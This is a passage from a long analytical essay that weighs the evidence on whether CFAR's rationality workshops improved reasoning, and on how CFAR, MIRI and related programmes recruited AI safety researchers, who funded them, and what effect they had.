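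That is probably true, since attempts to raise this kind of intelligence by training have a poor record. But if scores wouldn't count as evidence of success or failure, outsiders have to rely on CFAR's impressions. Another user argued that a project still looking for the right measure needs much more evidence before anyone believes it works.

### Controlled studies of debiasing

Psychologists have had more success when training people to avoid a few specific errors and testing them on those errors. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to play a computer game or watch an instructional video. One experiment covered three biases, including confirmation bias, the habit of looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The other covered three more, including anchoring. The players made judgments, got personal feedback on their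 mistakes and practised again.

Biased answers fell by at least 32% immediately after the game and by at least 19% after the video. At least two months later, the reductions were still at least 24% for the game and 19% for the video. These are substantial effects for a single session, and they suggest that Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter was too pessimistic. Practice with feedback reduced bias, although warning people about hindsight bias had barely helped them.

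People in such a study know that their judgment is being tested, so Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge hid the test in ordinary coursework. For their 2019 paper, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, they followed 290 graduate students who trained with a game about confirmation bias at different points in their course. The coursework included a case in which students decided whether a racing team with a history of engine failures should enter a race. The case is modeled on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and students who look only at the races with failures miss the pattern that shows racing is dangerous.

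Students who had already trained chose to race less often than those who hadn't. The timetable, not random assignment, determined who trained first, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The result is still some of the best evidence that debiasing can help people who don't know they are being tested for bias. But it concerned only one decision, which depends closely on the bias the game covered.

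In a 2021 review, *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Hans Korteling, Jasmin Gerritsma and Alexander Toet found only 12 suitable studies that followed people for at least two weeks, and only one with evidence on a different kind of task from the one used in training. They concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to say that training to reduce cognitive biases substantially improves real decisions.

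Researchers have studied ordinary teaching of critical thinking much more often. In a 2015 meta-analysis, *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically*, Philip Abrami and colleagues combined 341 results and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations. Discussion and work on realistic problems seemed to help, especially when combined with individual mentoring. CFAR's small classes used all three, but most of the courses in the meta-analysis lasted far longer than CFAR's four days. The studies also mostly measured students' scores on critical thinking tests, not how they made decisions that mattered to them.

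### Forecasting and the Brier score

Forecasting tests judgment more cleanly, because predictions can eventually be checked against events. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence agency ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events, such as a government falling by a certain date. Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who ran the winning team, described the tournament's first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014).

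Researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to a short course on probability. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average different estimates and to watch for common biases. The trained forecasters were more accurate than the untrained. Working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together also helped.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which penalises a forecast according to the square of its distance from what happened. For each possible outcome, one takes the probability the forecaster gave it, subtracts 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the sum. Suppose a forecaster gives a government a 70% chance of falling, and it falls:

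(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18

If the government survives, the score is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 2, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Because the errors are squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving their honest probability. Exaggerating confidence raises the score more when the forecast is wrong than it lowers it when the forecast is right.

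In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues analysed all four years of the tournament. The course took less than an hour, and in each year the trained forecasters' Brier scores were between 6% and 11% better than the control group's. A 10% gain would reduce the score of 0.18 in the example to 0.162, equivalent to a forecast of 71.5% instead of 70%. This difference is too small to notice in a single forecast, but it is a real advantage over hundreds of questions.

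This is better evidence than anything CFAR collected about its own workshops, because the researchers assigned the training at random and the forecasters could not know the answers in advance. It also makes one part of Yudkowsky's argument more believable, since teaching can evidently improve people's judgment about unfamiliar events. Chang and colleagues suspected that longer training would have a larger effect.

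But CFAR's workshops differ from the tournament course in content and feedback as well as length. Only a few CFAR classes teach people to estimate probabilities. After their training, tournament forecasters also made many predictions and saw how they had scored, and this practice, like the training, improved their accuracy. A workshop participant who goes home to write a thesis gets no such scores. The tournament's questions usually had answers within a year, while a person who estimates the risk from AI may never get one.

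### Alexander's argument about practical success

In April 2009, several years before most of these studies, the blogger Scott Alexander posted the essay *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* on LessWrong. He granted that ordinary good sense and scientific literacy are very useful, but asked what more readers gained from what he called extreme rationality, the more advanced material on biases and probability that they got from Yudkowsky and Hanson.

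Readers often told him that their thinking had become clearer, but few could name a practical success that resulted. He also did not see successful people using such methods unusually often. He guessed that the correlation between extreme rationality and success was closer to 0.1 than to 1, and perhaps 0.2 in a field such as finance. He suspected that one reason was that many people already know what they ought to do, such as exercise, but fail to do it, and a better estimate of the benefits would not change that.

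If rationality and success both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.1 means that a person in the more rational half of the population has about a 53% chance of being in the more successful half. Alexander had no data behind the 0.1 figure, but CFAR's later results are consistent with a modest effect. A year after their workshops, participants reported working in better ways but didn't earn significantly more.

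Yudkowsky suggested a possible answer that month in another essay, *Incremental Progress and the Valley*. A little rationality might make people worse off for a while, because they lose some comforting errors before they learn enough to benefit. This may happen to some people, but the idea is hard to test because a teacher can always say that a student who doesn't succeed hasn't learned enough yet.

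In *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?* (2019), the blogger Jacob Falkovich objected that reading essays isn't practice. He compared rationality to basketball, which nobody expects to play well without a lot of training. That is a fair reply to a survey of people who had mostly read a blog. CFAR's classes on habits and planning also address the failure to act that Alexander had noticed. But if Falkovich is right, people who train hard should do clearly better, and neither the 2012 trial nor the 2015 study could show that.

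Supporters of AI safety could accept Alexander's estimate and still want the training. Success in most careers depends heavily on luck, contacts and hard work, and people get many chances to correct their mistakes. Someone choosing an approach to alignment to work on for ten years gets fewer chances, so a small improvement in judgment might be worth more. This argument is only a reason to test whether the training improves such choices, and nobody has measured an effect.

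### Transfer to unfamiliar research

The case for teaching rationality to AI safety researchers depends on transfer, which means applying a skill in a different setting from the one where it was learned.

Transfer often fails even when two problems have the same solution. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also kill healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people thought of this without help. Others first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. About 30% of them solved the medical problem, and about three-quarters did when the experimenters hinted that the story might help, so many of them had the idea they needed but hadn't thought of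 using it.

Critics of general training go further and argue that research skill is mostly knowledge of a field. William Chase and Herbert Simon found something similar in chess in 1973. After a glance at a position from a real game, a master could put back far more pieces than a beginner. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage almost vanished. The master remembered patterns learned over thousands of games, but had no better memory for objects in general. Similarly, a mathematician may see that a proof will fail because she has watched fifty similar proofs fail, and a class on overconfidence can't replace that experience.

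Research on training general abilities supports the same conclusion. In 2019 Giovanni Sala and colleagues reviewed meta-analyses of memory exercises, video games, music and chess lessons. People improved at what they practised and at similar tasks, but the benefit to dissimilar skills was close to zero when the comparison groups also did something engaging. None of these programmes taught people how to reason, so the review is only indirect evidence about CFAR's training.

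Rules of reasoning seem to transfer better. In 1986, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett reported telephoning students from an introductory statistics course at home, for what the students thought was a survey about sport. One question was why baseball's best newcomer usually does worse in his second year. On some of the questions, students who had nearly finished the course were more likely to recognise, without any hint, that luck plays a part and tends to even out, which they had learned in class as regression to the mean.

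The subject people study also affects their reasoning. In 1988 Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Nisbett followed American graduate students for two years and tested their statistical reasoning about everyday life and science. Psychology students improved by about 70% and medical students by about 25%, but chemistry students hardly changed. Chemists rarely have to deal with the messy, uncertain causes that psychologists and doctors face.

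Given these findings, rationality training could still be useful, but as an addition to technical knowledge. Double crux won't make up for being unable to follow the mathematics of machine learning. Someone who knows the field may still benefit from asking how often similar projects have worked, or what result would prove an idea wrong. Practising those questions on many real problems from the field, over months or years, would probably give the best chance of transfer.

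In September 2016, CFAR ran a special programme for machine learning researchers, which it hoped would make them more careful when they thought about the effects of AI. A year later, CFAR reported that it had had difficulty assessing how well the programme had worked.

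## Programmes that recruited AI safety researchers, and their results

A workshop may have helped with AI risk by bringing a researcher into the field, even if nobody can show that it improved the researcher's judgment. From 2009 MIRI ran programmes for this purpose, later together with CFAR. Recruits usually read Yudkowsky's essays or his Harry Potter novel, answered an invitation, passed some kind of selection, and spent days or weeks living alongside people who already worked on AI risk. Some then had an interview or a trial, and a few got jobs.

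### Fellowships at MIRI

In the summer of 2009, 15 LessWrong readers lived and worked together in a large house in Santa Clara, California, as guests of MIRI. That December, Salamon invited more people to come as visiting fellows at any time of year, join MIRI's projects and think about their careers. She posted the invitation on LessWrong, so most people who saw it already knew the arguments about AI.

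Luke Muehlhauser moved along this path unusually fast. He was an atheism blogger who began reading LessWrong, came to MIRI as a visiting fellow in 2011 and was its executive director by the end of that year. His successor, Nate Soares, was a software engineer at Google who had read the Sequences. Soares joined MIRI as a researcher in 2014 and took over the following year. Finding two leaders in a row among its founder's readers was a success for a small institute, but we can't infer from these two cases how many other visitors left and did something else.

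The MIRI Summer Fellows Program of 2015 was more like a course, in which CFAR combined its own classes with work on MIRI's research problems. By 2017 it was called the AI Summer Fellows Program. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists five people who joined the research staff that year. MIRI also held three research workshops, one on the ideas of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher outside MIRI. It invited software engineers to spend the summer training for research posts, and hired one of them.

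Because there are so few posts to fill, a single excellent researcher could justify the cost of a programme. But the small numbers also make the programmes hard to judge, since a difference of one hire in a given year could easily be luck.

### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

MIRI and CFAR recruited on a larger scale through the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops of 2018 to 2020. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher, spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach. He handled participant intake, taught classes and led discussions about AI risk. He also did most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineers and managed grants that let people study machine learning for three months. He thought the workshops' name was slightly misleading because they also accepted technical people from other fields.

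In *AIRCS Workshop*, a programmer called Arthur, formerly a researcher in logic and automata theory, described how he came to apply to MIRI. He discovered MIRI through the Harry Potter novel and then read the book edition of the Sequences. In February 2019 Yudkowsky shared a Facebook post by Shlegeris, who wanted every effective altruist working as a software engineer to apply to MIRI if they could imagine wanting a job there. Arthur did not quite fit either description, but he applied.

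He took an easy online quiz and had two one-hour calls. In the first, he told the interviewer that he wasn't convinced MIRI's work was important. He pointed out that MIRI relied on donations, so it had a reason to be persuasive whether or not it was right. He expected that to end his application, but it didn't. The second call tested his knowledge of computer science. MIRI then paid him to spend 14 hours over two days on a programming problem, and invited him to a workshop in California before making a decision.

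The workshop lasted five nights and four days. MIRI paid for the travel and food of about 20 participants, whose knowledge of AI safety varied widely. One was writing a related doctoral thesis, while others had come out of curiosity. They attended classes of about 70 minutes in small groups. Several classes, including double crux and Focusing, came from CFAR's general course. The participants also spent a lot of time "circling", a group exercise in which people try to notice and describe what they feel and think in the moment. One participant asked why they were doing this when they had only four days to talk about AI.

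In one of the AI sessions, Shlegeris compared the computing power of brains with that of present and future computers. His figures implied that a supercomputer should already be able to simulate a human being. He asked the participants what was wrong with the argument. Arthur thought it left out most of the work, since having a computer fast enough to run a program doesn't make the program work. He kept the long version of this answer to himself, partly because he didn't think it would help him get the job.

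Arthur repeatedly asked the staff why they thought there was at least a 2% chance of AI destroying all life in the next century. He accepted that if the chance was that high, a hundred researchers should spend their careers on AI safety. One person answered that fewer than ten breakthroughs separated current systems from AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Another argued that if this approach stalled, people would get there by simulating a brain. Arthur replied that either route might need decades of basic research, which companies wouldn't fund and universities increasingly couldn't. He had just had the class on double crux, and the crux he found was that he was much more pessimistic than the staff about the future of research.

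A few days after the workshop, MIRI turned him down. He had also failed to find out what he would have done there. MIRI's decision in 2018 to keep most of its new research private probably made this harder.

Shlegeris replied in the discussion of *AIRCS Workshop* that Arthur was a smart person and a good programmer who had done well on the paid task, as expected. He had guessed before the workshop that Arthur didn't know enough about AI safety to fit in at MIRI straight away, but had thought it worth a gamble. Salamon added that the workshops were only partly for MIRI's recruitment. Some participants went straight to MIRI, and some later did safety research elsewhere. Others came back several times over months or years, or realised that the field didn't suit them.

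She counted it as a good outcome whether participants joined MIRI, joined another organisation, came back or gave up, so almost nothing they do afterwards can count as failure. It is still reasonable to be pleased when someone finds out with little time or effort that a career is wrong for them. To judge the workshops, one would need to know how many people followed each route and what they would have done otherwise.

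Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, was already working with MIRI and had been to perhaps eight or ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to explain AI safety to other programmers without giving them a bad impression of MIRI. His case suggests that the workshops also trained advocates, although a count of new researchers would not include him.

The pandemic ended this form of recruitment. *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* describes an application submitted on 26 February 2020 and an online test taken in early March. MIRI promised to get in touch once the pandemic allowed it to hire again, but the applicant was still waiting more than two years later.

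### Summer schools and scholarships for teenagers

CFAR helped to run SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, a free two-week course in the San Francisco area for very able high school students. It taught students this young because they can still choose what to study, whereas people who hear about AI safety at 30 may already have a career. In 2016 CFAR began an eight-day European version called EuroSPARC, which developed into ESPR, the European Summer Program on Rationality. The courses covered a broad range of subjects and were not openly about recruiting AI researchers.

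SPARC and ESPR both look for students with evidence of talent in science and mathematics, such as good results in the international olympiads. *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, an essay on the EA Forum, contrasts them with school talks about effective altruism, which reach an unselected audience and tend to have disappointing results. According to the essay, a decent number of the programmes' former students went on to work directly on the problems that effective altruists consider most important.

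The courses may deserve some credit for that, but a teenager who wins medals in mathematics is already more likely than most to end up in AI research, and some would have found LessWrong without help. The courses could still have changed which part of AI the students chose to work on. Testing this would require comparing them with equally good students who applied but didn't get a place.

The Atlas Fellowship started in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy and the charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. It planned to give 100 students aged 19 or younger a scholarship of $50,000 each and a summer programme in the Bay Area. Scholarships that large attract talented people who would never have applied for a course on reasoning, as intended, but also people who mainly want the money. They also give all applicants a reason to appear interested in the organisers'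 concerns.

### The Harry Potter novel

Many recruits first came across these ideas in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which has 122 chapters and about 660,000 words. In Yudkowsky's version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at wizard school well educated in science. He experiments to find out how magic works, and is often too pleased with his own cleverness.

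In an early chapter Harry sets his future friend Hermione a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule, and she can test other sets of three against it. The rule is any three numbers in increasing order, but most people guess a narrower one, such as "numbers that go up by two", and then test only sets that fit their guess, such as 10, 12, 14. Every test succeeds, so they announce their rule with confidence. They could discover the mistake by trying a set that their guess rules out, such as 1, 2, 10. In Wason's experiment only about a fifth of people got the rule right the first time.

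Readers learn that lesson in a few pages without having to care about AI, which is probably why the novel reached people who wouldn't have started on the Sequences. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on behalf of effective altruist donors, recommended a $28,000 grant to give copies to winners at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. Oliver Habryka, who explained the recommendation, thought the novel had a good record of interesting talented people in rationality and existential risk.

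People on the EA Forum objected that the grant would pay for printed copies of the novel, which anyone can read free online. Some doubted that fan fiction was the right introduction to a serious subject, and worried about how the grant would look to outsiders. Another possible objection is that students who receive the novel as a prize don't know the donor hopes it will influence their choice of career.

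The objection about price is weaker than it looks, because the grant was meant to get the students' attention, and few olympiad winners would otherwise have looked for the text. If one more of them became a good alignment researcher because of it, $28,000 would be cheap, but it would be hard to find out whether that had happened. Habryka's evidence came from people who had read the novel and joined the community, so it left out those who read it and lost interest.

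### Who paid, and why

Participants paid for CFAR's mainline workshops but usually not for its AI safety programmes, so donors had to cover the cost of those. Most of the money came from people worried about AI. According to *What's going on at CFAR?*, one reason they donated was that CFAR recruited for MIRI in particular. In a 2017 appeal, CFAR told donors that the number of free programmes it could run rose roughly in line with its donations.

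Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, was the largest institutional donor. These are six of its grants to CFAR:

| Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $304,000 | SPARC, over two years |
| 2016 | $1,035,000 | $915,000 for workshops and improvements to the organisation; $120,000 for EuroSPARC |
| 2018 | $1,000,000 | General support, over two years |
| 2018 | $560,000 | SPARC, over two years |
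| 2020 | $375,000 | General support |
| 2022 | $700,000 | SPARC |

The grants in the table add up to about $4 million, of which about 42% was for teenagers. The last grant, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality*, came two years after CFAR stopped its regular workshops for adults.

Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* explains the first general grant. The funder was primarily interested in CFAR's workshops because they introduced people to the effective altruism community or strengthened their ties with it. The explanation also mentions CFAR's wish to increase the supply of people for work on AI risk. When Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2018, it added a hope that people with outstanding potential would choose careers that did more good, and it gave the same reasons in 2020. According to Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality*, the funder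 was especially interested in SPARC because students might learn about effective altruism there.

Better reasoning is not the main factor in any of these explanations. A donor with these aims would be satisfied if participants made the right friends and changed careers, even if they reasoned no better than before. CFAR's weak evidence that its training improved reasoning therefore mattered little to its largest institutional donor, which needed to know what participants did afterwards.

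### What CFAR counted

In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon recalls that some of CFAR's roughly 1,900 guests moved to the Bay Area, went to work at MIRI or helped to found the Future of Life Institute. The institute began in 2014 and the next year used $10 million from Elon Musk to start one of the first large grant programmes for AI safety research.

In January 2017, CFAR published *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk*, which tried to estimate how much credit it could take for these results (CFAR, 2017). It described organisations in which CFAR alumni had played a large part, and individuals who worked on AI safety and related problems. It compared each person's path with a guess at what would have happened if they had never encountered CFAR.

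CFAR's impact report later that year covered more people. CFAR surveyed its alumni and interviewed some who seemed to be doing especially important work. One reader counted about 22 alumni with a very high impact whose paths CFAR believed it had affected, or around 2.5% of all its alumni. The reader asked what CFAR counted as having "affected" someone.

A person would count as affected whether CFAR had persuaded them to leave a job in advertising or only to accept an offer from MIRI a week sooner. CFAR also chose its case studies because they had turned out well, so they are good evidence that it sometimes changed careers, but not of how often it did.

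### The 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy collected better evidence in the autumn of 2020, when it surveyed people who worked, or might work, on the problems it considered most important for the long-term future, including AI risk and engineered pandemics. Its advisers suggested people whose careers looked especially valuable. It invited 242 of them, offered each $200 for a survey that took about three hours, and got 217 replies.

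In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose reported that the respondents rated 34 influences, including organisations, authors and discussion sites. Yudkowsky's writing was among the most important on all the main measures, along with the career advisers 80,000 Hours and the works of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. CFAR and LessWrong were in a second group, which did as well as or better than the first on some measures and worse on others.

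On one measure, Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", with equal deductions for harm. It then multiplied each person's points by a rough guess at the value of their career. On another measure, people named the four things in their lives that had most increased the good they expected to do. Fewer than 16 of the 217 people (under 8%) named CFAR, but the answers varied so much that it still ranked fourth among the organisations, people and works mentioned.

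Overall, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, books and other writing 20–30%, and groups and discussion sites 10–20%. On the one measure that allowed Rose to include personal contacts, conversations with particular people received about 30%. This fits the idea that a workshop can recruit people just by introducing them to each other.

The respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, and on average they thought 16 would have been best for them. This offers some encouragement to supporters of summer schools, but the respondents were glad they had joined, and such people often wish they had started sooner. The survey did not include anyone who attended at 16, felt uncomfortable and never came back.

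Rose acknowledged that the survey mostly recorded success stories, which limits all the results. It also mostly recorded influences from 2015 to 2018. Even among these successes, respondents had more complaints about organisations and writing connected with the rationalist community than about the others. Some of the advisers who suggested respondents worked for organisations on the list, and respondents knew that a major funder would see their names with their answers. The survey is still the best evidence that CFAR and Yudkowsky's writing helped bring people into the field, because many respondents owed CFAR nothing and could have left it out of their answers.

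### How many would have come anyway

None of these numbers is a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Take an invented example. A programme has 100 guests, and 10 of them later enter AI safety. Seven of the ten would have done so anyway, because they had read the Sequences and were already applying for jobs. The programme's effect is:

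10 − 7 = 3 people

Suppose a programme cost $300,000 and ten of its participants entered AI safety research, but seven of them would have done so anyway. The programme spent $30,000 for each participant who entered the field and $100,000 for each researcher it added. Reporting only the first figure makes it look more than three times as cost-effective as it was.

The true effect could be even smaller. Suppose two other guests had planned to enter the field but disliked the people they met and went into medicine instead. Nine people would then have entered without the programme, so it added only one. And if MIRI has one vacancy and hires a guest over an equally good candidate who didn't attend, the field gains nobody unless that candidate finds another job in it.

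The subtraction also leaves out some benefits. One of the seven might start two years earlier, or avoid a bad research project because of someone they met. When few people worked on AI safety, two extra years from a good researcher were worth a lot.

Nobody can observe what a participant would have done otherwise, and participants are poor judges of it. A fair test would admit borderline applicants at random, then follow both those admitted and those rejected for several years. CFAR's 2012 trial was far too small for this. If a camp raised the share who entered AI safety from 7% to 10%, as in the example, a trial would need well over a thousand people in each group to detect the difference reliably. CFAR had about 1,900 participants in nine years, so it could hardly have run such a trial.

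### Yudkowsky's complaint

The counts also give all researchers equal weight, but Yudkowsky did not consider them equal. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on LessWrong, a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He complained that he had waited years for someone else to write it. He thought that agreeing with the list didn't qualify anyone to do the central work on alignment, and that a real equal could have written something like it unprompted. He had tried hard to find or train people who could replace him, and he believed he had failed.

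He was just as gloomy about the rest of the field. In his view, most researchers worked on problems they could make progress on, whether or not a solution would help. He also doubted that paying brilliant people from other subjects large salaries would solve this, because he thought they couldn't tell good alignment work from bad.

Thirteen years after finishing the Sequences, Yudkowsky could hardly name one researcher who met his standard, which reflects badly on the plan behind them.

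Christiano replied later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that the danger was serious but rejected the list as a test of ability. He argued that it mostly collected points people had made before and reflected what Yudkowsky happened to find important. He thought other researchers had not written it because they had better things to do, including making more careful arguments about the difficulties they thought mattered most.

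Christiano's argument is stronger here, because Yudkowsky's test can't distinguish people who are unable to see a problem from people who have looked at it and disagree. But the test's weakness doesn't show that the field was doing well. Many researchers who thought Yudkowsky too pessimistic also believed that nobody yet had a reliable way to align a system much more capable than people, and by that standard no recruiting programme had reached its goal.

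### MIRI's turn to advocacy

MIRI had already lost confidence in much of its own research, announcing in December 2020 that the private line of work it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. It had wanted engineers for this work, so some of the people who came through the computer science workshops had joined a project that MIRI soon gave up. The failure was probably not their fault, and they could still use their skills elsewhere.

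In January 2024 MIRI put public communication and policy ahead of technical research. Its leaders now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they wanted governments to stop the development of more powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for an international ban on such development in their 2025 book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

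The change affects which recruits are useful. The programmes looked for a handful of extraordinary mathematicians, which suited an institute that needed to prove theorems, but a campaign for a treaty needs writers, lawyers, former officials and many sympathetic voters, most of whom will never hear of LessWrong. Some of the earlier work remained useful, since Soares had been one of Yudkowsky's readers and both men had spent years explaining AI risk to strangers. But anyone planning a public campaign in 2012 is very unlikely to have begun with small, expensive workshops.

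By 2024 most technical work on AI safety took place outside MIRI, in universities, independent organisations and AI companies. People who entered the field because of the Sequences or a CFAR workshop could therefore do good research whether or not MIRI still wanted it, so MIRI's change does not show that the recruitment was useless.

### People and ideas for the AI companies

The most serious charge against the whole effort is that, through those companies, it helped create the danger it was meant to prevent. In *What's going on at CFAR?* Salamon writes of the rationalist community's "tendency to enable AI companies" and hopes that a culture in which people trust their own judgment might reduce it.

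Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met the investor Peter Thiel in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI organised. Thiel became one of their first backers. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the account of how DeepMind's founders met Thiel doesn't rely on his tweet.

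Ideas may have mattered as much as introductions. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will be the most powerful technology in history can decide to stay away from it, to make it safe, or to build it before someone worse does. Yudkowsky wanted his readers to make it safe, but he couldn't control what they decided.

The effect of recruiting people is harder to judge. OpenAI was in the second group with CFAR in the 2020 survey, because some OpenAI employees said that working there had increased the good they could do. Open Philanthropy had itself given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Someone who joined OpenAI after a CFAR workshop would therefore have looked like a success in 2020, but a person who believes OpenAI made a catastrophe more likely would count that recruit against the programme. In the invented example, the programme has done harm if one of the three extra recruits speeds up dangerous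 work more than the other two make it safer.

Defenders reply that powerful companies would have built advanced AI anyway. After 2012, when neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising images, Google and others had obvious commercial reasons to spend heavily on it. On this view, people who worry about safety can do more good inside these companies than outside.

That is a good answer to the claim that rationalists caused the AI industry, but a weaker one to the claim that they sped it up. People who think alignment needs more time can't consistently treat a year or two as unimportant. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour, and its effect is disputed. They meant it as a step towards alignment, but it later helped to make ChatGPT a commercial success. Christiano defended the work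 in 2023, arguing that it had probably brought advanced AI forward only slightly and that learning how to train systems this way was worth it.

Nobody can determine the net effect from the available evidence, because it depends on how fast AI would have developed without these people. But the DeepMind introduction shows that the founders of the effort were poor at predicting who would use their ideas, and how.

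### Recruitment in 2026

CFAR has stopped recruiting, so it can no longer use the argument that brought in most of its money. When Salamon wrote *What’s going on at CFAR?*, the organisation had no proven way to pay for itself. It owned a venue at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, which it could sell to cover a few years of its modest costs. If the new approach couldn't support itself, she planned to close CFAR rather than go back to the old one.

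Other organisations have taken over the recruiting. The best known is MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which began in the winter of 2021–22. It pairs each participant with an experienced researcher for about ten weeks of work on a research project. Mentors can see how participants do research before anyone offers them a job, so recruiters have less need to guess from a quiz, a few conversations and four days in a shared house. Many applicants have never been to a rationality workshop. In 2009 reading Yudkowsky was almost the only way into the field, but people can now learn about AI risk from newspapers and university courses.

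## Whether one organisation can both teach reasoning and recruit for a cause

For nearly five years, CFAR taught a general course in reasoning while most of its donors hoped it would help with AI risk. In December 2016, it publicly announced that AI safety came first and was its explicit aim. Salamon (2016) wrote in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would pursue this aim by teaching people to think better, without telling them what to think.

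### The announcement of December 2016

Salamon believed that AI safety lacked good shared thinking more than it lacked supporters. Making advanced AI safe was a research problem, and nobody yet had views that would solve it if widely adopted. A campaign telling people to wash their hands can save lives because doctors already know that handwashing works. When nobody has found a treatment, spreading the current best guess does little good, and people who have repeated that guess in public may find it harder to give up.

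CFAR would therefore work mainly with small groups whose thinking might affect the outcome. Salamon listed machine learning students and researchers who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing a career, and people with a serious interest in how thinking works. General workshops would continue, partly because CFAR needed the fees.

She promised "Brier boosting" instead of "signal boosting" (spreading a message). The name comes from the Brier score for forecasts, and readers soon pointed out that lower Brier scores are better. One of them, Jonah Sinick, made the more serious complaint that the score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If four people give an event probabilities of 50%, 40%, 1% and one in a million, and it happens, they score 0.50, 0.72, 1.96 and 2.00 on the scale from 0 to 2. The last person does barely worse than the third, despite having thought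 the event 10,000 times less likely. Sinick preferred a logarithmic score. With a penalty of −log₂(p), the four get 1, 1.3, 6.6 and 19.9, so the score separates people who disagree about how unlikely a catastrophe is.

CFAR could easily have changed the name, but keeping the promise was harder because it had hardly measured participants' accuracy and so couldn't tell whether its training improved it.

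Later that month Zolayvar (2016), in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, invited people to discuss the change. In a reply, Salamon wrote that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk". She admitted she hadn't yet worked out how to explain what she meant.

The phrase describes a common arrangement, though it sounds contradictory. A government may fund number theory in the hope of better codes, while the mathematicians make more progress by studying whatever interests them. Salamon likewise wanted some workshops that didn't start from AI safety, because she thought people needed to play with ideas to develop a full art of rationality. But at CFAR, some of the people who hoped for results on AI also decided which exercises to keep, whereas government officials don't usually choose which theorems mathematicians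 prove.

### Objections from readers and donors

Many of the objections came from people who agreed that AI safety was important. One commenter on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* expected even stronger pressure on participants to accept the community's consensus about AI without thinking it through. If that happened, CFAR would add to the problem it had just described by bringing more people with copied opinions into the field.

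A lawyer who had attended one of the 2011 camps gave the fullest objection, in the comments on Salamon's follow-up post, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety, and the good things*. The lawyer argued that CFAR's staff would spend nearly all their working hours and most of their social lives with people who put AI first, and would be tempted to discover and promote only methods of reasoning that support that priority. The lawyer thought this could happen even if everyone was perfectly honest. If people who worry about AI are also alike in other ways, teachers who meet only them will miss what other people know.

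Another reader, Alyssa Vance, had noticed a possible gap of this kind. She thought people around CFAR practised judging ideas far more than having them. A friend of hers had proposed starting a country in Antarctica by melting the ice with nuclear power plants. She considered this stupid, but about six months later the friend came up with a profitable business plan and carried it out.

The lawyer expected to stop making modest annual donations. Another donor had already held back because CFAR seemed to favour certain causes. That donor now refused to give "even 1 cent" but offered to fund a neutral replacement more generously. A third reader liked the change and intended to keep giving.

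CFAR also risked losing students. One person who had enjoyed a workshop that May said they had been willing to go partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. They were very sceptical of MIRI's work on AI and embarrassed by its reputation. They dreaded telling friends about CFAR and hearing, "oh, the basilisk people?" The basilisk comes from a notorious LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it.

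Several readers wanted CFAR to go on teaching anyone who came, and a new organisation to improve reasoning about AI. In principle, MIRI and CFAR had already divided the work in a similar way. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records someone from MIRI explaining that MIRI had once been busy with rationality training, which CFAR and other groups now handled. But in 2016 MIRI and CFAR still shared staff, office space and donors, so their legal separation did little to make CFAR's teachers independent.

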